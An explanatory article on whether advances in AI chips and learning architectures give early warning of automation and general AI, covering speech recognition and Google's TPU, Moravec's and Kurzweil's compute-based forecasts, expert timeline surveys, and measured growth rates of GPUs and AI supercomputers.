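# Hardware and architecture trends as early signs of automation and general AI

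## What makes a chip or a learning architecture an early sign of automation?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often study computer hardware and the designs of learning systems for early evidence of which work machines will take over, and when. A new chip or kind of neural network appears in a data centre or research paper some years before any effect shows in wages, job counts or productivity figures, so someone who understood the connection could in principle predict the effects. Economists use the term leading indicator for a measure that tends to change before the outcome they want to forecast. Building permits, for example, rise before construction does. In AI, the outcome may be the automation of one occupation or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

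Predicting workplace automation from better chips depends on five steps. Better hardware makes a certain amount of calculation affordable. A suitably designed learning system turns that calculation into an ability, such as recognising the words in a recording. The ability covers a task that people do at work. Doing the task by machine becomes cheaper than paying a person to do it. Finally, firms adopt the machine. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed, and tracking chips alone shows only whether the first has happened.

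Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI system. Its usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Training adjusts a model on data until it performs well, and inference runs the finished model to do work. The two can call for different machines. When Google built its first chip for neural networks, it bought ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) for training and used its own chip for inference, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

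That chip, the TPU, is specialised, meaning that it does a narrow class of calculations faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor. Its core is a grid of 256 by 256 small units. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second, so the grid does 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion, operations per second. These operations use short whole numbers, so they are not strictly FLOP, and comparing chips by their headline speeds requires checking which kind of arithmetic each figure refers to.

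Architecture here means what the parts of a learning system compute and how they connect. Most large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. A transformer processes each item in a sequence using information from the others, through a step called attention.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the programming tasks that AI agents complete reliably at about half an hour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites nearly five hours for one leading model of the same winter. Much of the difference probably comes from the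 success rate, because the longer figure requires success only half the time. Both figures are already old. By May 2026 METR, which produced the five-hour estimate, had measured a model at 16 hours or more, though it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### The chain in one case: speech recognition

Speech recognition is old enough to trace from an early forecast to a mass-market product. In 1976 Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that a $20,000 machine for recognising connected speech would be possible within ten years. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Reddy later co-wrote, reviews that forecast. The machine took longer than ten years, but the cost then fell so far that many smartphones came with better recognition for free.

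For a long time, hardware determined the pace of progress. Reddy cites Moore's Law as a doubling, every 12 to 18 months, of the computation that a given sum buys. Dragon Systems organised itself around this trend. It could sell only what the ordinary office computers of the day could run, so it always aimed to build the best speech recogniser that would run on them in real time. Its dictation program took 15 years to develop, and Reddy and his co-authors credit its success to simplified algorithms that gave better value for money, rather than to a lower error rate.

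The architecture of speech recognition systems changed around 2010. Until then, the leading systems treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each of which makes certain sounds likely, and scored the sounds with a mixture of bell curves. Researchers had tried using neural networks for the scoring in the early 1990s, but neither computers nor training methods were good enough to train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Once both had improved enough, deep networks replaced the bell curves, but most of the older system stayed the same. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the new systems cut word error rates by 30% compared with traditional approaches, the biggest gain in 20 years.

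Whether this ability covered a task is hard to settle. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured professional transcribers at their normal work and found that they got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. A team at IBM found these figures odd enough to commission its own transcriptions, and reached a different conclusion in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017): parity was attainable on Switchboard, though nobody had achieved it yet, and "a distant dream" on CallHome. CallHome was harder for the machines partly because nearly all the training recordings resembled Switchboard. The human error rate also depends on how carefully people work. Earlier work cited in the Microsoft paper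 had found disagreement between transcribers of 4.1 to 4.5% when they worked with extreme care and 9.6% when they worked quickly, so a machine with an error rate of 6% would beat only the quick transcribers.

Google built the TPU to avoid the cost of expanding its data centres. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size to run the new speech networks on conventional processors. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity for practically nothing. After the projection, they designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. It ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day.

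Cheap general-purpose hardware made the deep network possible, and the network then created demand for the specialised chip. This order does not fit the simple chain. A forecaster who took the TPU as the first sign of machine speech recognition would have been about five years late. The TPU was, however, an early sign that a large firm expected to run such networks at enormous scale.

Phone users soon adopted speech recognition, but this is a poor example of automation in the economic sense, because nobody had been paid to type other people's search queries. Automated telephone menus that respond to speech, which Reddy and his co-authors call a commercial success, are closer to work that a firm would otherwise pay people to do. An ability can reach a very large number of users with little visible effect on the labour market.

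### Opening and closing a category of work

A signal opens a category of work to automation when it gives good reason to expect that machines will do that work at an affordable cost sooner than people had thought. It closes a category, though seldom permanently, when it pushes that date back. The IBM paper did both. It left the transcription of conversation between strangers looking close, but made the transcription of family calls look further away than talk of human parity had suggested. A slowdown in the growth of computing would also close categories, even if nobody discovered a new difficulty in the work itself.

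There is some evidence that AI abilities rise gradually across many text-based tasks rather than jumping abruptly in narrow groups of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested this using more than 6,000 such tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025, and the improvement was broad. The sample includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the results don't cover physical work such as plumbing. For text work, they would mean that categories of tasks become automatable gradually, with no clear starting date. A 70% success rate is close to useless to a firm unless it can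 identify the failures cheaply.

### Three tests of a leading indicator

Many things change before automation does. To decide whether one of them is worth tracking, a forecaster can check how far ahead of automation it changes, how often it gives false alarms or misses, and whether its link to automation stays the same over time.

An early sign must appear far enough ahead of the change to give people time to act, but not so far ahead that it tells them little. In speech recognition, about five years passed between the arrival of deep networks and the installation of Google's chips. That is ample time to design a chip, but rather little for someone choosing what to study. The neural networks of the early 1990s came about twenty years before the real change, and an observer in 1995 could not have distinguished them from a dead end.

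False alarms and misses can be counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters identify ten new chips and architectures as early signs of automation. Three of them lead to the predicted automation within the predicted time, and automation also reaches two other kinds of work for which nobody had seen a sign. Then seven of the ten alarms were false, and the indicator missed two of the five outcomes. Nobody has kept such a list for AI. People remember the transformer and forget the designs that failed, which makes architectures seem to have been more reliable signals than they were. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that AGI forecasting as a whole has no set of resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

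Stability is the hardest test for hardware trends to meet. If computation per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, it grows between ten thousand and a million times in 20 years. Yet the biggest gain in speech recognition over two such decades came when researchers changed the architecture. Deep networks needed the cheaper computation, so hardware mattered throughout, but the accuracy gained from an extra unit of compute depended on the design that used it. A rule of thumb relating compute to accuracy from before 2010 would therefore have failed afterwards. Measures of ability are also unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems.

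Researchers seem to regard hardware as one input among several. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked some of them how halving each of five inputs would have affected AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, ahead of halving data, funding, algorithmic progress or researcher effort. The differences were modest, and surprisingly many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some misread the question. The survey is weak evidence against the view that cheaper computing explains nearly all AI progress.

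### Which outcome is the signal a sign of?

A forecaster must choose which outcome to predict before applying any of the three tests, and in AI that choice can matter more than any chip. In the same 2023 survey, for example, Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

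That is a gap of 69 years between two events that look almost identical. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation is left. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about labour had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. The most common category they named was computer and mathematical work, which is their own field. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation".

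Respondents may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, although both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their RAND report, which language models largely drafted under human review, when they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The form of the question also changed the answers. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines the two equally. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that a later round of the survey moved both targets nearer, to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Because wording alone can produce gaps this large, it seems unwise to treat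 any one of these dates as what AI researchers believe.

Forecasts can't be compared by their labels either, because surveys define the terms differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", and they gave a 50% chance of it arriving by around 2040 to 2050, but the machines only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) used a definition of "AGI" that was stricter on performance, requiring machines to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile, but looser on scope, covering only occupations that are mainly non-physical.

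The targets sit at different points on the chain. AGI, defined as "most economically valuable work at or above human level", concerns abilities and the tasks they cover, with no condition on price. HLMI and full automation of labour, in the 2023 wording, add the price condition but do not require adoption. A chip is weaker evidence for forecasts of unemployment or faster economic growth, because these concern what happens after adoption, which is more links away.

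How much later that last stage comes is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, with rates above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

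## How did Moravec and Kurzweil forecast machine intelligence from computer power?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, both used trends in computer hardware to predict when machines would become intelligent. Each estimated how much computing the human brain does, plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought in the past, and extended the curve until it reached the estimate for the brain. This method leaves out most of the steps between a chip and an automated job. It relies on people finding suitable programs soon after computers are fast enough to run them.

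### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood fairly well what it does, and he had spent years writing robot vision programs that do something similar. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. As Moravec (1998) explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

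1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He multiplied this by 1,000 MIPS for the retina to estimate that a machine would need 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, to match human behaviour overall. The estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Moravec thought it was probably too low for simulating each neuron.

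Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the close contest supported the estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency separately. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, an efficiency of one third might have seemed just as plausible.

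The same essay matches increasing computer speeds to particular tasks in machine vision. This is the closest Moravec's work comes to linking levels of hardware to automation.

| Speed (MIPS) | What a program can do in real time | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
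| 100 | Follow a road | Long trips by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional sense of space | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in 3.6 seconds. The slower computer could already find the objects, but too late for most purposes. Moravec had this problem with his own robot, the Stanford Cart. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview he gave to *New York* magazine, describes the Cart standing still for 10 to 15 minutes before each metre of travel while a computer of about 1 MIPS processed its images. At 1,000 MIPS the same work would take less than a second.

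A ladder like this helps predict when an existing program will be fast enough to use, but it is much less useful for tasks nobody knows how to program. Moravec acknowledged that his data stopped at 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

To turn a speed into a date, a forecaster can use the formula

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(target speed ÷ present speed).

According to Moravec, an individual AI program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every 12 months, as he thought they were doing in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. At the 18-month rate of the 1980s, it would take until 2024, and at the two-year rate of earlier decades, until 2033. Moravec expected home computers to reach the target before 2030.

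He expected supercomputers to have more than enough power by about 2008, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human". He thought machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense once they cost less than people, which he put at about $1,000 for a "brain". Unlike many later forecasters, he included the price of the work in his forecast from the beginning.

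Several readers disputed the brain estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a published discussion that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) opened. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina may not be typical of the brain, and that Moravec should have scaled up by number of neurons rather than by volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but this arithmetic makes it too large. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons or one twice the size with the same resources. Sandberg also made an estimate from signals between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS.

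The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, a difference of about 13 doublings. That difference would move the forecast by about 13 years if computer speed doubled every year, and by about 27 if it doubled every two years. A bad brain estimate therefore has a fairly small effect on this kind of forecast as long as exponential growth continues, but the forecast could still be wrong if suitable programs fail to appear.

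### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had not kept pace with the enormous improvement in computers by 1998 because AI researchers had never had the better machines. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers' budgets fell about as fast as computer prices. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), where he summarizes a chapter from his next book, gives the cost of the machines they used as $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

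By 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a basic personal computer, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Their machines finally began to get faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same period, programs became able to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. The timing fits Moravec's argument, though the biggest gain in speech recognition came later, with deep networks.

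Hanson asked whose computer power determines how fast AI progresses. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If it is the power of the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that this had also stopped growing. Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

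Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He had tried the Connection Machine himself in 1992, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it for his robot program, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would have multiplied the computing power of that 1% by 100, putting them about seven years ahead, but he guessed that the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the transfer would still have increased progress.

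Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If a thousand researchers each have a workstation, each machine is powerful enough for full AI in year 20. If only ten researchers remain and share the whole computing budget, each has a $10 million machine, which reaches the same power in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much on computing per researcher therefore saves only six years, because prices fall so quickly.

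He did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because luck plays a part and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a considerable concession, because if the number of attempts matters, computer power alone does not set the pace, and the forecast also needs an estimate of how many attempts success will take. Hanson made this point in his last reply, where he asked for an economic production function, a rule that gives the rate of discovery for a given number of researchers and amount of computing.

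He also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis and the recognition of speech and handwriting had all improved along with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and he asked why faster computers should solve those. Moravec replied that the researchers had made "a giant mistake" in studying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also provide the knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks might matter in extreme cases but held that, for the time being, computer power set the pace of progress.

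Large language models give some support to both men. These models depend on a great deal of knowledge, as the researchers Hanson had in mind said programs would. Many of those researchers expected people to write the facts down one by one, but training extracts them from vast amounts of text, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

Moravec thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but companies have instead spent billions of dollars on GPUs to train their models. He partly foresaw this. His 1998 essay describes factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that learn from large sets of examples. The manufacturer then copies the results into every robot it sells. But he based his dates on the cost of running a humanlike mind and made no separate estimate for training one. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026) raises this problem in *30 Questions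 for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions written with the help of language models.

### What Moravec predicted for 2010 and 2030

People quote different dates for Moravec's forecast, partly because he revised it several times. Moravec (2004) recounts the revisions in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected arrival |
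|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

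Moravec's predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030 in only 25 years of forecasting. This slip is less bad than it looks, because the two early dates depended on huge public projects that never happened. Between his two books, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold and his target price for a machine fell tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computing prices had fallen faster than he expected.

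His recollection of *Mind Children* seems slightly off. The book predicted 10 trillion operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Gwern also gives $1,000 as the price in the 1988 forecast.

Moravec gave separate dates for robots. Platt (1995) interviewed him for *Wired* in *Superhumanism* and reported that he expected "universal robots" capable of complex operations by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040. Elon University's collection of old predictions includes his claim from the same interview that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots". In 1998 he told the commentators on his essay that robots would probably match a lizard's perception and movement by 2010. He therefore expected about ten years to pass between the affordable computer and the machine that could take over all human work.

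A newer date, 2028, comes from coverage of the *New York* interview. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans visited Moravec at home for the profile, published in July 2026. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec's lines for human and machine computing crossed four decades after 1988, which gives 2028. That year does not appear in Moravec's own 2004 account, and using it turns a rough date for hardware into an exact date for human-level AI. Asked whether the old prediction still held, Moravec said that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

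Moravec's forecast for supercomputers came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, as he noted. IBM's Roadrunner passed a quadrillion operations a second in 2008, ten times his higher estimate for the brain. Neither computer led to a humanlike machine. Moravec could reasonably say that roboticists had no access to such computers, but this also means that the arrival of sufficient hardware gave very little indication of when anything would happen.

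The $1,000 machine Moravec forecast also seems to have arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, does about 100 trillion FLOP/s, and $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,200 in today's money by Gwern's conversion. This comparison favors Moravec, because a graphics card reaches its top speed only on very regular calculations, and one of its arithmetic operations is not equivalent to one instruction on a general-purpose computer. He made the same distinction with Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. If every operation counted equally, Google's first TPU, at 92 trillion operations a second, would have nearly equalled a human brain in 2015.

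Kagan-Kans is sceptical of the method too. According to Infobae, he considers the historical price data rudimentary and the brain calculation dubious, and notes that computing power has grown at uneven rates since 1988. He still thinks the emphasis on computing power was brilliant and the prediction proved accurate. Moravec attributed that accuracy to luck, according to Huxiu. Calling the prediction accurate seems premature, since Moravec's date for machines that outdo people at every job is still 14 years away.

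### The flood and the order of automation

Moravec compared advances in computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. He placed arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. He wrote in 1998 that the water had reached the foothills and, at the present rate, would cover the peaks within half a century.

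This order reflects what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is relatively easy to make computers do things that people find hard, such as chess and abstract reasoning, and very hard to make them do what a one-year-old does without effort, such as recognising a face or picking up an object. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had many millions of years to make perception and movement efficient and automatic. Abstract thought is recent, so people do it slowly and rather badly, which makes their performance easier for a machine to match.

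The lower part of the landscape matches events well. Machines had taken over arithmetic decades earlier, and Deep Blue had just won at chess. In theorem proving, Moravec could cite the program EQP, which in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. That is about 150 trillion instructions, or a second and a half of work for the machine he thought would match a brain. But machines were still not good at mathematics in general, and programs that could work through a wide range of problems stated in ordinary language came only with large language models.

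Hand-eye coordination has come late, even later than Moravec expected. He forecast a universal robot by 2010 but has a robot vacuum cleaner instead. According to Huxiu, he told *New York* that his latest vacuum is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. Language models can already write text and code, and Gwern wonders whether this confirms Moravec's paradox or contradicts it.

Progress in AI seems to have only partly matched Moravec's forecast. He predicted that machines would lag in physical work, and they have. But he also counted perception among the hard things, and computers learned to recognise faces and speech long before they could reliably tidy a room. Social interaction was one of the peaks in his landscape of human abilities, the areas hardest for computers to reach, yet chatbots that can't wash dishes now hold long conversations. Reading a person's expression or calming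 a patient may still be difficult for machines, but Moravec's landscape doesn't separate these skills from conversation by text.

One possible reason is that the picture has a single water level, so only computer speed determines which task computers master next. The order also depends on the available training data and the architecture that learns from it. Text was abundant and the transformer learned from it very well, but nobody had a comparable stock of recorded hand movements. Text tasks therefore moved ahead of others that Moravec would have expected computers to master sooner.

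Moravec was broadly right about the hardware, but he did not expect neural networks to be the programs that made it useful. He thought that an advanced AI would consist of custom-designed modules, each coded for particular abilities, and in 1998 he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior for robots" to neural networks. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the same corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon. Huxiu recounts that Moravec thought the networks resembled a cargo cult, copying the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, and that ChatGPT's conversational ability surprised him.

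### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Moravec's work strongly influenced Kurzweil's charts of computing power, according to Huxiu. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil generalized the trend into a "law of accelerating returns". He argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new chips. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He therefore expected price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, to keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals.

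Moravec had seen signs of the same feedback. Chip designers had replaced their drafting boards with computer workstations, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers had shrunk from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months.

Kurzweil calculated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2019, about ten years before Moravec's date for a lower target. He had predicted that a computer at the same price would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Reaching the 2019 figure from there would require a 20,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every eight months.

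The 2009 figure was good. By 2008, graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars could do a trillion operations a second. The 2019 figure was far too high. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, which then sold for around $1,000, did about 13 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic and about 100 trillion in the less precise kind that neural networks can use. The card fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 1,500 on the first measure and 200 on the second. Price-performance had kept improving, but it was doubling more slowly.

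Kurzweil's book also made many predictions about how people would live and work in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, split them into separate statements and asked volunteers to grade each one on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported that the volunteers rated a little over 40% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, that share fell to about a quarter, and volunteers rated more than half of the predictions outright false. Kurzweil himself had put the 2009 figure at 86%, but he used a different list of predictions.

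These percentages depend on how someone divides a paragraph into statements and how strictly the volunteers read them, so small differences mean little. But the fall between 2009 and 2019 is large enough to suggest that Kurzweil's curve was less reliable over twenty years than over ten. His overestimate of computing speed for 2019 also supports this.

Some predictions would have failed even with better hardware. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009, for example. Speech recognition was on sale by then, but most people kept typing. Other predictions came true later than he expected. He wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, which was rare that year but is common now.

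## How fast is AI hardware improving, and which measure should a forecaster watch?

Moravec and Kurzweil both tracked how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. Forecasters can now also track the peak speed of one chip, how fast it can fetch data from memory, the size of the largest group of chips working together, and the total capacity of all the world's AI chips. News reports tend to call any of these measures "computing power", but they grow at very different rates.

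The choice of measure greatly affects the forecast date. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. At the rates given below, that means about 34 years for the memory bandwidth of a chip, 17 years for the speed that a dollar buys, and seven and a half years for the largest supercomputers. Moravec's formula would produce a date that looked well founded with any of these rates.

### How fast each measure grows

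Most of the figures come from three sources. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on more than 500 machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps databases of AI chips, their sales and the data centres that house them. Epoch AI counts capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same combined peak speed, apparently in 8-bit arithmetic.

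| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.62× | 1.4 years | 2007–2025 | Peak 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Price-performance | 1.41× | 2.0 years | 2007–2025 | Peak 16-bit speed per dollar of release price | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Since 2023 | Average dollar spent on AI chips | Epoch AI |
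| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.23× | 3.4 years | 2007–2025 | Peak bandwidth, same GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Largest supercomputers | 2.5× | 9 months | 2019–2025 | 16-bit speed | Pilz and colleagues |
| Largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | August 2024 to May 2026 | H100 equivalents | Epoch AI |
| New capacity sold | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 | H100 equivalents per quarter | Epoch AI |
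| Installed capacity | 3× | 7.6 months | 2025 | H100 equivalents in total | Epoch AI |

The figure in the first row depends on the number format. Chip speed grew 51% a year at 32 bits. At 64 bits, which many scientific simulations need, it grew between 20 and 40% a year, depending on the type of GPU. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so a chart that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic shows faster progress than one that uses a single format. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, mixes formats in this way, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it gives nearly double their own growth rate.

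Some of the growth in chip speed also came from changes that Nvidia can't easily repeat. It added 16-bit arithmetic units in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one step, in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, and a smooth curve fitted from 2007 to 2025 spreads that jump over the whole period. Nvidia's latest chips are also bigger because they join two pieces of silicon, which the study counts as one GPU. The top models now draw 1,100 watts, up from 171 in 2007, and their release prices rose by 23% a year.

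Price-performance takes those higher prices into account. The two estimates in the table are closer than they look, because Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation and Epoch did. Both show much slower progress than the 12-month doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s. Progress was also uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster with only the first eighteen months of data might have concluded that price-performance had stopped improving.

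The largest supercomputers improve faster than single chips do because companies also buy more chips for each machine. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a venture capital firm's report that uses Epoch's data, splits the growth equally, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the speed per chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This gap affects the record for the largest machine less than it would affect an estimate of total capacity, provided no larger machine has been kept secret.

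The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown a little faster still. Epoch AI lists 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, in September 2024 and 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. That is nearly three doublings in 21 months. But a site can house several separate systems, so its capacity is an upper limit on what one training run there could use.

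### Installed capacity and new sales

Global AI computing capacity exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest site then had about 3% of the total.

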